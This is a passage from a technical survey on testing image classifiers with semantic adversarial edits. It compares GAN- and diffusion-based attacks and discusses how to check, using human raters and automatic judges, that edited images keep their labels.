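| Fader Network: glasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader Network: age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Fader Network: glasses, age, smile | 3.0% | 87.0% |
| Cascade: glasses, age, nose shape | 18.0% | 55.6% |
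| Cascade: age, nose shape, eye shape | 20.0% | 93.0% |
| AttGAN: glasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN: the same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

With Fader Networks, the gradient search found far more failures than random sampling, and it found more when editing three attributes than when editing one. The accuracy of a second classifier, which judged age, fell to 48–70% with one attribute and 7–28% with three. But each combination of attributes had its own Fader Network, so the number of attributes was not the only difference between the networks.

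The AttGAN rows avoid that problem because both use the same pretrained model. Adding eyebrows lowered the accuracy from 70.4% to 39.4%, which Joshi and colleagues present as a gain from the extra attribute. But the random column shows that ten random tries with only five attributes had already found failures for about two thirds of the faces, so most of the failures existed without the eyebrows attribute and the gradient search had missed them. Adding eyebrows may instead have helped the search move on from settings where it was stuck. A tester should therefore start the gradient search from several random settings, including the worst one found by sampling.

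Training one Fader Network on several attributes is difficult, so the cascades chain single-attribute networks instead. Each network edits the output of the one before, and the search adjusts all their values together. Adding attributes did not reliably lower the classifier's accuracy. The cascade of glasses, age and nose shape left it at 18%, although nose shape alone had left it at 14%. Each network also reconstructs the face again, which blurs it. This may be why random tries on that cascade lowered accuracy to 55.6%, although random tries on the other cascade left it at 93%. A run with every attribute at its original value would have separated the effect of reconstruction from the effect of the edits.

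The comparison with pixel attacks is less useful. Joshi and colleagues measured the largest change that their best multi-attribute edits made to any pixel, and let the pixel attacks change every pixel by up to that amount, 1.74 on a scale from −1 to 1. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, while PGD, which repeats small gradient steps, reduced it to 26.2%. The limit is 87% of the full range, which is enough to replace the whole picture, so PGD's result probably reflects its settings more than the strength of the classifier.

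### Nonlinear generators and weaker attacks

Joshi and colleagues also report that more nonlinear generators gave weaker attacks. This finding comes from artificial data, not from the face generators. They made noisy copies of ten MNIST digits at 10 by 10 pixels and trained a small network to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then replaced the generator with two simple formulas, in which the $k$ columns of $U$ are fixed patterns of pixels and $\delta$ lists the numbers that the search controls:

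$$\tilde x=x+UU^{\top}\delta\qquad\text{or}\qquad\tilde x=U\,\mathrm{diag}(\delta)\,U^{\top}x$$

The first formula adds patterns to the image, and the second rescales patterns that the image already contains. Using more patterns made the attacks stronger, and adding patterns gave stronger attacks than rescaling them. Applying a rectifier (ReLU), which sets negative pixel values to zero, weakened the attacks from both formulas.

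Joshi and colleagues call the effect of nonlinearity somewhat surprising and leave the explanation to future work, but nonlinearity may not be the cause. For a given image, both formulas change in proportion to $\delta$, so nonlinearity in the search variables cannot explain why adding beat rescaling. Rescaling is more limited because even a large $\delta$ adds little of a pattern that the image hardly contains. The rectifier does make the formulas nonlinear, but it also rules out every failure that depends on negative pixel values, and the search gets no gradient from a pixel stuck at zero. These limitations are specific to the two formulas and the rectifier, so they give a tester no reason to expect that a search with a more realistic generator will find fewer failures.

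The accompanying theorem does not settle the matter either. It covers only the additive formula and a linear classifier that separates two round clusters of points. If $m$ is the distance from a cluster's centre to the boundary, $\sigma$ the spread of the cluster and $\epsilon$ the largest change to any pixel, then the probability of a successful attack on a random point is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(m-kC\epsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\qquad\text{when } m\ge kC\epsilon$$

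where $C$ depends on the patterns and the classifier. For a fixed $C$, the limit rises with $k$. The theorem therefore allows attacks with more attributes to be stronger, but it doesn't show that they are.

### Interpolating between two feature maps

In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu and colleagues begin with an ordinary edit. StarGAN, an attribute-conditioned encoder-decoder, produces a version of the face with one attribute switched, such as pale skin or a slightly open mouth. The search then looks for an adversarial image between the original and the edited face. It can blend the two in two ways. One is to blend the attribute lists $c$ and $c'$, which takes a single number $\alpha$:

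$$c^*=\alpha c+(1-\alpha)c'$$

The other is to blend the feature maps $h$ and $h'$ that the generator computes for the two versions, and then decode the result:

$$h^*=\beta\odot h+(1-\beta)\odot h'$$

Here $\beta$ has a separate weight between 0 and 1 for every number in the feature map, and $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. Gradient descent adjusts these weights for up to 500 steps to minimise

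$$\max\{\kappa,\ D(x^*,x_{\text{target}})\}+\lambda\sum_{\text{neighbours } p,q}\|\beta_p-\beta_q\|^2$$

$D$ is the distance between the face-verification model's representations of the edited face and a photograph of a different person. If $D$ falls to the threshold $\kappa$, the model accepts the two as the same person. The second term penalises differences between the weights at neighbouring positions to prevent a speckled result. The search needs gradients from both the generator and the target classifier.

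Qiu and colleagues tested this with 17 attributes on 1,280 people from CelebA. The table shows the percentage of faces that a ResNet-101 verification model accepted as the chosen other person, at thresholds where the model would wrongly accept one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 pairs of different people.

| Method | Threshold of 1 in 1,000 | Threshold of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain edit, best of 17 attributes | 0.08% | 0.00% |
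| Search over $\alpha$ | 0.08% | 0.00% |
| Search over $\beta$, last feature map before the decoder enlarges it | 100.00% | 99.45% |
| Pixel attack by Carlini and Wagner | 100.00% | 100.00% |

At the looser threshold, the model accepts 0.1% of strangers without any edit, so neither the plain edits nor the search over $\alpha$ did better than chance. Nearly all the successes came from choosing $\beta$ position by position. A picture labelled "pale skin" does show paler skin, but that change alone would not have fooled the model. The task was difficult because the edited face had to pass for one particular stranger. A tester who checks only whether the model still recognises a person when they smile might find more failures from plain edits.

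The attributes still made a difference. At the stricter threshold, pale skin and glasses worked better than arched eyebrows or a slightly open mouth, which succeeded less than half of the time. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models are more robust to changes in local shape than to changes in colour. But the two feature maps also limit what the search can do, because

$$h^*-h=(1-\beta)\odot(h'-h)$$

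The value of $\beta$ has no effect where the edit leaves the feature map unchanged. Pale skin changes the whole face, so the search can adjust many positions, whereas an open mouth changes mainly one region. The success rates may therefore reflect how much each edit allows the search to make hidden changes, and be weak evidence of which attributes confuse the model.

The result also differs somewhat from an edit with pixel noise on top. As a baseline, Qiu and colleagues edited faces with StarGAN and then ran the pixel attack on them. Of the baseline images made to fool the ResNet-101, 3.5% also fooled a ResNet-50, compared with 10.8% for the feature-map search. The feature-map images also fooled deployed face-verification services more often than the pixel-based ones. The feature-map search's changes follow the edited parts of the face and depend less on the details of one model, but a tester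 still cannot describe them in words.

### Why staying within the decoder's range is not enough

A decoder can produce pixel-like changes if its code is large enough, so the changes found by the feature-map search aren't necessarily semantic, even though every image comes out of a decoder. In the extreme case, the code is the image itself and the decoder copies it. The decoder can then produce any picture, including any picture with adversarial noise, so a latent search is equivalent to a pixel attack.

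Some real codes come close to this. The feature map that Qiu and colleagues blended for street scenes had 1,024 channels at 16 by 16 positions, or 262,144 numbers, while the picture had 196,608 pixel values. The starting noise of a pixel-based DDIM has exactly as many numbers as the image. If its matrix of derivatives $J$ is invertible, then for any small pixel perturbation $\delta$ there is a latent step

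$$w=J^{-1}\delta$$

that produces it. The part of a perturbation that no latent step can produce, $\nu$ in the section on the manifold hypothesis, is then zero. Stable Diffusion's VAE code is smaller, at 16,384 numbers for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, but this is still thousands more than anyone could name. By contrast, the latent attack of Stutz and colleagues searched codes of only ten numbers on its learned manifolds.

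A simple calculation shows why freedom leads to hidden changes. Suppose that a classifier's score is roughly linear near an image with $n$ pixel values, and that the search may move only along $k$ random directions. For a step of a given length, the largest change in the score is then typically a fraction

$$\sqrt{k/n}$$

of what an unrestricted pixel attack could achieve. For a face of 112 by 112 pixels, $n$ is 37,632. A search along one direction needs a step 194 times as long as the pixel attack, and a search along 17 needs one about 47 times as long. Attribute directions are not random, so the real ratios differ, but the trend is the same. With more freedom, a smaller change is enough, and if the objective also penalises visible change, the search will prefer one that nobody notices.

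The description of an edit should be enough to recreate the failure. If the search finds a smile of strength 0.6, the tester can make a plain smile edit of that strength and classify the result. If the failure disappears, the smile was not the cause. For a feature-map search, the tester can run a similar check by replacing all the weights in $\beta$ with their average, which keeps the overall strength of the edit but removes the position-by-position choices. Repeating the same edit on other photographs, as Wang and colleagues did with digits, is also useful.

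### Steering a diffusion model towards a wrong answer

Diffusion-based attacks either steer the image while it forms or optimise the noise from which it starts. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, mainly do the first. They start from random noise and ask the model for an image of the correct class $y$. After each denoising step produces an image $\bar x_{t-1}$, they move it slightly towards a chosen wrong label $y'$:

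$$\tilde x_{t-1}=\bar x_{t-1}+\sigma_t^2\,s\,\nabla\log p_f(y'\mid\bar x_{t-1})$$

Here $p_f$ is the probability that the target classifier assigns to the label, $s$ sets the strength of the push, and $\sigma_t$ is the amount of random noise at that step. The next denoising step can remove some unnatural-looking details. When the image is complete, the program uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the starting noise and runs the process again.

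To make the result resemble a given photograph, the program first maps the regions that support the correct label. It then blends a noisy copy of the photograph into those regions at every step. The diffusion model needs no further training, but the search needs a classifier's gradients.

On ImageNet, ScoreAdv's images made with gradients from a ResNet-50 fooled that network 97.6% of the time and nine other networks 51.20% of the time on average. AdvDiff, the best earlier diffusion attack in the comparison, averaged 49.66% on the nine, and PGD averaged 23.81%. ScoreAdv's lead over AdvDiff was small here, and AdvDiff did better on two of the nine networks. With gradients from VGG-19, ScoreAdv averaged 50.93% and AdvDiff 43.71%.

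These figures measure how well the attack fools classifiers, but they don't show which change is responsible. The images that Song and colleagues generated from scratch have no reference photograph, so there is no edit to name. Even when there is a reference photograph, the gradient can alter every pixel value at every step and isn't confined to an attribute. Huang and Tang describe changes of this type as semantically coherent but imperceptible, and a tester can't name a change that nobody can see.

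Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, use DDIM inversion to recover the starting noise of a real photograph, then optimise that noise. They found that even slight changes to it could severely alter the content of the picture. When a single objective combined similarity and a wrong answer, the search could make the attack more successful by letting the similarity decline, so they separated the two aims.

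In the first stage, they fit a small set of LoRA weights to the photograph, so that the model reproduces it even from disturbed noise. The second stage raises the classifier's loss by changing the noise $z_T$:

$$m\leftarrow m+\frac{g}{\|g\|_1},\qquad z_T\leftarrow\Pi\big(z_T+\mu\,\mathrm{sign}(m)\big)$$

The gradient $g$ measures how each number in the noise affects the loss, $m$ accumulates gradients from earlier rounds, $\mu$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ keeps the noise within a fixed distance of where it started. This is a standard pixel attack with noise values in place of pixels. Computing $g$ exactly requires backpropagating through every denoising step. To save memory, the program can recompute intermediate results as needed, or skip backpropagation through these steps and use a multiple of the gradient at the output of the last one. It also steers the last few denoising steps and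 averages the gradient over several slightly altered versions of the image, so the result depends less on one classifier.

Jiang and colleagues report that their images fool unseen classifiers more often than earlier attacks while staying close to the originals. But they define closeness as having "minimal, semantically negligible differences", whereas someone testing how a classifier responds to smiles wants a meaningful difference. They can also optimise the numerical representation of the text prompt instead of the noise, but the optimised numbers need not correspond to any words, so the edit may not be more meaningful.

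A tester can still search semantically with a diffusion model by limiting what the search can change. With a diffusion autoencoder, for example, the tester can keep the stochastic code fixed and adjust only the strengths of a few editing directions. The tester can also use the finite-difference method from the last section to estimate the gradient of the classifier's score without backpropagating through the denoising steps.

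### How entanglement and jumps mislead the search

Restricting the search to named controls does not guarantee that the named attributes cause the failures. Suppose that the target classifier's score for the correct person is

$$1-0.1u-2v$$

where $u$ is the strength of the smile, $v$ is apparent ageing, and the label changes when the score reaches zero. A clean smile edit would need a strength of 10. If the smile control also adds 0.2 to $v$ for every unit of smile, the score falls by 0.5 per unit and the label changes at a strength of 2. The search reports a serious weakness to smiling, although 80% of the drop comes from age.

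A second control can make this worse. Suppose a control for an open mouth also adds 1 to $u$ but subtracts 0.2 from $v$. Gradient descent will then raise the smile control and lower the mouth control, because both moves reduce the score. If it moves them by equal amounts, the changes to the smile cancel and the ageing effects add up. When each control has moved by 1.25, the label changes, but the face smiles no more than before. Some of the gain from extra attributes in published attacks may come from combinations like this.

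Joshi and colleagues reduced a gender classifier's accuracy to 14% by adjusting only the nose-shape attribute, but such results can be hard to interpret. If larger noses were more common among the men in the generator's training photographs, the edit may also have changed other features that people use to judge gender, and some of the classifier's changed answers might then be correct. Joshi and colleagues name the difficulty of separating attributes as a key obstacle.

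Abrupt changes in the generator's output can also stall a gradient search. Suppose the classifier fails when the output of the generator $g(z)=\tanh(20z)$ is positive. At $z=-0.5$, the output is almost flat, so plain gradient descent hardly moves, even though half of the values between −1 and 1 cause failures. Ten random values from that range would almost certainly include one that does. This may be why ten random tries beat the gradient search on the five-attribute AttGAN, but Joshi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

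If the search crosses a sudden change, it usually stops at the first wrong answer and returns an image from beyond that change. The edit strength it returns may be well above the point where failures begin. The tester can correct this by repeatedly halving the interval between the last setting that gave a correct answer and the first that gave a wrong one.

### What constraints cost

To keep the other attributes fixed, the tester can add a penalty to the search. With the chosen editing directions as the columns of a matrix $A$ and their strengths in $\lambda$, the objective becomes

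$$\min_{\lambda}\ \ell\big(G(z+A\lambda)\big)+\gamma\sum_k\Big[s_k\big(G(z+A\lambda)\big)-s_k\big(G(z)\big)\Big]^2,\qquad |\lambda_i|\le\Lambda_i$$

As in the attribute search, $\ell$ is the lead of the correct label. The score for an attribute that should not change is $s_k$, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the penalty. Each $\Lambda_i$ is the greatest strength in a sweep at which the edit still looks realistic.

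The penalty requires running the attribute classifiers at every step, and the search can satisfy it without preserving the attributes themselves. Because the search only has to mislead the target classifier and keep the attribute scores constant, it may find a face that looks ten years older but has the same age score. The tester should therefore measure the final images with attribute classifiers that were not used in the search.

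The greater drawback is that the search finds fewer failures. In the tests by Qiu and colleagues, the success rate at the looser threshold was 100% for the search over $\beta$ but 0.08% for the search over $\alpha$, which could only blend the attribute lists. Joshi and colleagues likewise found that enforcing realistic edits made the attack harder, and that their classifier got some faces right despite severe artefacts. Finding fewer failures is a disadvantage for an attacker, but a tester can learn from a search that finds none. If a thorough sweep of one attribute finds no failures on 1,280 randomly chosen photographs, the share of similar photographs that would fail is probably below about 0.23%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the generator, direction and range of strengths tested.

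If the constrained search finds too few failures to be useful, the tester can relax one limit at a time and record when failures appear. If they appear only after the age penalty is removed, apparent age is the next attribute to test on its own. If they appear only when the search can adjust thousands of numbers at once, the classifier is vulnerable to small, structured perturbations, and training it on more photographs of smiling people is unlikely to fix that.

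## Checking that the edited image keeps its label

A search reports a failure when the target classifier's prediction changes, but the new prediction is wrong only if the edited image still has its original label. For example, if the edit turned a 1 into a 7, then "7" is the correct prediction.

The norm bound on a pixel perturbation guarantees that the image keeps its label, as it did for the robin in the first section. Semantic edits have no such guarantee, because even a short step in latent space may add a stroke to a digit or reshape a face, so someone has to check the edited images.

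### Why a search finds ambiguous images

Suppose a tester edits 10,000 photographs and 100 of the edits change the correct label. The classifier correctly gives the new label for 90 of these, and it makes real mistakes on 1% of the other 9,900 images, or 99 images. Expecting the original labels, the tester counts 189 failures, of which 90 (48%) are not errors, even though only 1% of the edits changed the label. A better classifier, with mistakes on only 0.1% of the other images, would produce about 10 real failures and the same 90 false ones, so the label check matters most for the best classifiers.

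An optimising search makes the problem worse because it moves the image towards the classifier's boundary between two labels. A good classifier's boundary is close to the point where people start to disagree, so a search that stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes produces an image whose label people may disagree about.

Song and colleagues give an argument for the opposite view. A generator turns a few numbers into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. For a random matrix $W$ with $m$ inputs, $n$ outputs and independent entries no larger than $K$, they prove that with probability $1-\delta$

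$$\frac1n\max_{\|\Delta x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|W\Delta x\|_1\;\le\;4\epsilon K\sqrt{\frac{m\,(m\log 2+\log\frac1\delta)}{n}}+\epsilon Km$$

The left side is the largest average change per output when each input moves by at most $\epsilon$. The limit is low for few inputs and many outputs, as in a generator, and high for many inputs and few outputs, as in a classifier. They infer that when the classifier predicts a different label from the one given to the generator, the error is more likely to be in the classifier.

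They acknowledge that the assumptions are strong. The average change per pixel is also the wrong measure of whether an edited image keeps its label. The stroke that turns a 1 into a 7 covers few pixels, so the average change is small even though the label is different. Human raters need to judge how often generated images keep their label.

### Digits made from scratch

Song and colleagues had no original photographs whose labels they could rely on, because they generated every image from scratch. Their generator was an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), which takes a random code $z$ and a label $y$ and comes with a second classifier $c$ that learns to recognise the labels during training. For an image $x=G(z,y)$, the search minimises

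$$-\log f(y'\mid x)\;+\;\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\big)\;-\;\lambda_2\log c(y\mid x)$$

The first term raises the target classifier's confidence in a wrong label $y'$. If any wrong label will do, $y'$ is the wrong label that currently has the highest score. The second term keeps the code close to a random starting code $z^0$, with no penalty for numbers in the code that change by less than $\epsilon$. Without this term, the search might return the same image every time. The third term rewards images that the auxiliary classifier still labels $y$. Song and colleagues hypothesise that the auxiliary classifier's errors are fairly independent of the target classifier's.

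They set $\lambda_2$ to 0 in all their experiments on MNIST, so the third term did not affect the results below. They gave the term a weight of 100 for house numbers and celebrity faces.

The main test used two classifiers with certified defences, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Kolter and Wong. For each classifier and each digit, Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images that the classifier misclassified. Five crowd workers labelled each image by choosing one of the ten digits, or "N/A" if the image was not legitimate or belonged to no class. The majority answer counted as the correct label. On real MNIST digits, this procedure matched the official label 99.6% of the time.

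The table shows the percentage of generated images that kept the intended label:

| Intended digit | Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier | Kolter and Wong's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 92.2 |
| 3 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| 4 | 94.7 | 93.7 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| 6 | 93.4 | 95.7 |
| 7 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| 8 | 96.8 | 96.3 |
| 9 | 95.0 | 93.5 |
| All | 86.6 | 88.8 |

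The 1s make up 10% of the images but nearly 40% of those that lost their label. One possible reason is that genuine 1s vary little, so the classifiers rarely get them wrong and the search has to distort them more than other digits. About half of the reported failures on 1s were false, which the overall figure does not show.

Every image in the table had already fooled the classifier, and the raters only decided whether it still showed the intended digit. These percentages are therefore not the share of attempts that succeeded.

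The results are consistent with the certificates. A certificate for an image proves that the classifier correctly labels that image and every image that differs from it by at most 0.1 at each pixel. Kolter and Wong's method certifies 94.2% of the MNIST test images, so an attacker limited to such changes can succeed on at most 5.8% of them. For the other classifier the limit is 35%. The classifier would correctly label a generated 3 that was within 0.1 of a certified 3, so every generated digit that kept its label and fooled the classifier must differ from each certified image of its class by more than 0.1 at some pixel. Checking whether the classifier's answer is stable around the generated digit would not show whether the answer is correct, because a wrong answer can be stable too.

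Song and colleagues also attacked classifiers trained to withstand pixel perturbations, this time choosing in advance which wrong label the classifier should give. The images kept their intended label in 85.2% of cases for MNIST, 84.2% for house numbers and 91.1% for celebrity faces, which the classifier labelled male or female. The auxiliary term was active only for house numbers and faces, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to show whether it helped.

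### How many raters have to agree

All five raters gave the same answer for only about half of the generated images, depending on the dataset. A majority rule accepts many images that some people read differently. If raters answer independently, the chance of accepting an image depends on the rule and on how many people would see the original label:

| Share of people who see the original label | At least 3 of 5 | At least 4 of 5 | All 5 |
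|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% | 97.7% | 77.4% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 73.7% | 32.8% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 33.7% | 7.8% |

The majority rule accepts two thirds of the images that 40% of people would label differently. Requiring all five to agree, as in the bird-or-bicycle contest described in the first section, excludes nearly all of these but also rejects almost a quarter of the clear images. Requiring four out of five is a reasonable compromise, and testers can also report the results under the other two rules.

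### Three separate questions

A label check answers one of three questions about an edited image, and the answers can differ:

| Edited image | Is the label unchanged? | Does it look real? | Did only the intended attribute change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 7 whose horizontal stroke has shrunk until it is a 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A smiling face with a smear across the cheek | Yes | No | No |
| A smiling face that also looks ten years older | Yes | Yes | No |

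If the label has changed, there is no error. If the image looks artificial, the error may never occur with real photographs. If something else changed too, the tester can't conclude that the intended attribute caused the error. To check for such changes, testers need the side-effect scores from the section on entanglement as well as human judgement.

Most of the generated digits kept their label, but they did not quite look real. Song and colleagues showed raters each generated digit next to a real one and asked which was artificial. Raters chose correctly 76.8% of the time for the images made against one certified classifier and 78.2% for the other. Guessing would give 50%. Raters more easily spotted digits from pixel attacks strong enough to fool the same classifiers at a similar rate, choosing correctly 92.9% and 87.6% of the time.

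Validity, a common term in software testing, does not require an image to keep its label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if it is recognisable as part of the input domain, such as handwritten digits, so a 7 that has become a 1 is still valid. They compared five test generators on three tasks, with 220 human assessors and two automated validators. The automated validators accepted 84% of the generated inputs, but not all of these kept the expected label.

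Some newer studies of diffusion-made images do not address whether the label still holds, or report only realism. Huang and Tang define an adversarial example as an image that the generator made for label $y$ and the classifier assigns to the chosen wrong label, with no condition on what people see. They report FID, LPIPS, PSNR and SSIM, none of which measures whether the image still shows $y$, so the 97.6% success rate on ResNet-50 is an upper limit on the share of real errors. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, do require that the label stay the same. They report that people rated their images as up to 90% more realistic than those of earlier methods, but this does not show how many images kept their label.

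*SCOOTER* sets separate conditions for an altered image's label and for how modified it looks. Most raters must give the altered image the same label as the original, and the classifier must give it a different one. On average, raters must judge the altered images to look about as modified as untouched images, within a small tolerance. The original image must have exactly one correct label, and the classifier must get it right. Otherwise an attacker could claim success by leaving a misclassified image unchanged, or by changing the classifier's answer from one acceptable label to another.

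Comparing edited images with untouched ones from the same collection is useful to a tester, because many ImageNet photographs are badly lit or blurred and an edited image only has to look as natural as those. In a study with 346 participants, none of the six attacks, three based on colour and three on diffusion models, produced images that passed as unmodified. Such images can still be useful for testing, because a person may notice an odd colour and yet recognise the object.

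### What FID cannot tell

FID appears in many of these papers as evidence of quality, but it cannot answer any of the three questions for a single image. It describes each of two sets of images by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of their features in a pretrained network, and computes

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Big)$$

The FID formula contains no labels. If an edit turned every 1 into a 7 and every 7 into a 1, the set as a whole could look the same and the FID could be 0, even though all of those labels would be wrong. The formula also doesn't match each edited image to the photograph it came from, so it can't show what an edit changed. A few badly distorted images among thousands hardly change the mean or covariance, so a low FID doesn't show that every image is realistic. LPIPS and SSIM compare individual pairs, but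 they measure how much an image changed, which is weak evidence of whether its label changed.

### Automatic checks and shared errors

The easiest check is to restrict the generator to one class, as Stutz and colleagues did to keep the original label the most probable one. This still lets through images from poorly trained parts of the latent space and shapes that were already ambiguous in the training data. Song and colleagues used a weaker safeguard, with one network for all ten digits, and their results for the digit 1 show how often generated images can fail to have the requested label.

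The risk that an edit changes the label also depends on the class. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) compared GANs, VAEs and diffusion models by the share of misclassified images that kept their original label. With diffusion models on ImageNet, more than 86% of the misclassified images starting from pizzas kept their label, but only slightly more than half of those starting from teddy bears did. GANs often did best on simple digits and worst on more varied photographs. The result of a label check on one class or dataset is therefore weak evidence about another.

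A second classifier can screen images automatically, but Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, point out that its approval does not guarantee a realistic image, so Song and colleagues' method still needs human evaluation. There are four ways in which the target classifier, the second classifier and people can lead a tester to a right or wrong conclusion. Let $y$ be the original label:

| People | Target classifier | Second classifier | Result |
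|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | another label | $y$ | The tester counts a real failure |
| $y$ | another label | another label | The tester discards a real failure |
| another label | another label | $y$ | The tester counts a false failure |
| another label | $y$ | $y$ | The tester overlooks that the target classifier missed a changed label |

In the second and fourth rows, the two classifiers make the same error, and the test makes the target classifier look better than it is. The case in the third row becomes more common if the search objective includes the second classifier, as it does in Song and colleagues' third term. The search can then fool that classifier too, just as it can fool the attribute classifiers in a penalty.

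Song and colleagues' results give an idea of how common shared errors are. They took images made to fool one MNIST classifier, kept those that people labelled as intended, and gave them to other classifiers. A tester who had used one of these as a label check would have discarded every image it got wrong:

| Classifier used as the check | Accuracy on real digits | Real failures it would discard |
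|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, ordinary training | 99.5% | 4.9% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 7.3% |
| ResNet trained on pixel attacks | 99.4% | 6.3% |
| Kolter and Wong | 98.2% | 15.7% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 95.8% | 22.9% |

When the search could also add noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, the values in the last column ranged from 15.1% to 37.0%. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a check. Training the second classifier on different photographs should reduce the overlap, but measuring the overlap that remains requires images labelled by people.

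For faces, the equivalent check uses another face-recognition network to score how well the identities in the two pictures match, and rejects the edit if the score falls below a threshold. It misses any change of identity that the network doesn't detect. It can also reject edits that preserve identity, and this error is harder to recognise. If a smile lowers the score, the score alone can't show whether the person really looks like somebody else or the matching network has the same weakness to smiles that the tester is looking for in the target classifier. ArcFace is an especially poor choice for images encoded with e4e, because e4e was trained to score well on it.

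### What human raters let through

People do not share a neural network's particular weaknesses, but their answers depend on the question they are asked. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) asked five annotators whether two images showed the "same item". The instructions told them to answer yes even if the second image had more or fewer accessories, and no if the object looked excessively distorted. These rules make sense for that study, but a high score under them does not show that the accessories stayed the same, and a "no" may mean that the object looked unrealistic rather than that its label changed.

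Naming the expected label can also lead raters to accept a doubtful image. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on images with increasing amounts of snow or cartoon style, annotators see the class name and choose one of three answers: they clearly recognise the class, the image seems to match now that they know the class, or it clearly does not match. The middle answer keeps doubtful images separate from those that annotators clearly recognise. Annotators also label a real photograph at the start of each class, which shows whether they know what the class looks like.

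The raters must also be able to see the change. *SCOOTER* excludes people who fail a comprehension check or a test for colour blindness, since colour-blind raters would miss many colour edits. It also notes that several earlier papers, including those by Joshi and colleagues and by Hosseini and Poovendran, reported no evaluation of image quality. In face recognition, raters may fail to match even two genuine photographs of a person they have never met, so the test needs genuine pairs of the same person and of different people for comparison.

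Even when nearly all randomly chosen edits keep their label, many of the failures a test reports can be false. *DILLEMA* (2025), a testing method that edits images with language and diffusion models, reports that human assessors recognised the original class in 299 of 300 edited images. These were a random sample of all generated cases, not only those that a classifier got wrong. Suppose one edit in 300 loses its label, and a classifier correctly rejects the old label for nine in ten of these and errs on 0.5% of the other images. The test would then report about 30 false failures for every 50 real ones.

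The results for driving scenes also depend on how the researchers handled disagreement. They asked 100 questions about whether the edit had preserved the road, discarded seven for lack of consensus, and reported that 98.9% of the rest kept their label. Counting all seven as lost labels would lower the rate to 92%. For pedestrians, the reported 84.6% comes from the 13 answers left after two exclusions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 98%. Studies should count images without consensus separately, because they are often the ambiguous ones that the check should catch.

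### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures, can check thousands of images at little cost. The published agreement rates are encouraging for some tasks, but none were measured on the question of whether a semantic edit preserved the label.

*SCOOTER* used GPT-4o to look for signs of modification. GPT-4o consistently flagged images from four of the six attacks, while human participants noticed all six. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of the internal features of diffusion models, gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B the same instructions as its annotators. In four of the five experiments with three annotators, the model agreed with an individual annotator about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But when the model's labels replaced the annotators' labels, one difference between two experimental conditions shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage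 points and was no longer statistically significant.

A judge's agreement with people also depends on how many labels it can choose from. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares how the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B and the majority of human annotators rated the harmfulness of 328 generated images. They agreed on 62.2% of the images with four labels, and on 82.6% with "safe" and "partial" merged. A judge that separates broad categories fairly well may therefore be unreliable at the finer distinctions that ambiguous edits require.

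Even people agree only partly on which image matches a description. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) studies whether automatic metrics prefer typical-looking pictures to correct ones. Its annotators chose which of two images matched a description, and their average agreement was 0.681 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of annotators ranged from 0.405 to 0.874. A preference for typical pictures would be a serious fault in a label check, because the judge might reject an unusual but correct image, such as an old woman with a beard, the kind of combination a tester wants to try.

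A judge can also have a high overall agreement rate with people and still be useless. If 50 of 1,000 edited images have lost their label, a judge that always answers "label unchanged" agrees with people on 95% of the images but catches none of the 50. The tester should report the share of lost labels that the judge catches and the share of images with intact labels that it rejects. The judge may also make the same errors as the target classifier, especially if both use the same pretrained image network.

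### A short protocol

1. Choose photographs with one clear label that also pass the control run on their unedited reconstructions.
2. Prepare four kinds of image for rating: photographs, unedited reconstructions, edited images that the classifier got wrong, and edited images that it got right. Shuffle them and do not tell raters which is which. No rater should see two versions of the same photograph at this stage.
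3. Use at least five raters per image. Check that they understand the task, are paying attention and can see the relevant colours.
4. Ask for the label first, without naming the expected one. Offer the full list of labels, or a manageable selection that includes the classifier's answer, plus "cannot tell". For face recognition, show the image beside another photograph and ask whether both show the same person, with genuine matches and mismatches mixed in.
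5. Ask separately how real the image looks, and compare the edited images with the unedited reconstructions. A low score for both points to the generator, and a low score only for the edited images points to the edit or the search.
6. Show a different group of raters each reconstruction beside its edited version and ask them to describe every change they see. Keep the automatic attribute scores as a second record.
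7. Fix the acceptance rule before looking at the results, for example four matching answers out of five. Keep "cannot tell" and split votes as a separate category.
8. If there are too many images for people to rate, use an automatic judge to sort them, then have people rate a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected images. Checking only the accepted ones would miss the real failures that the judge threw away.

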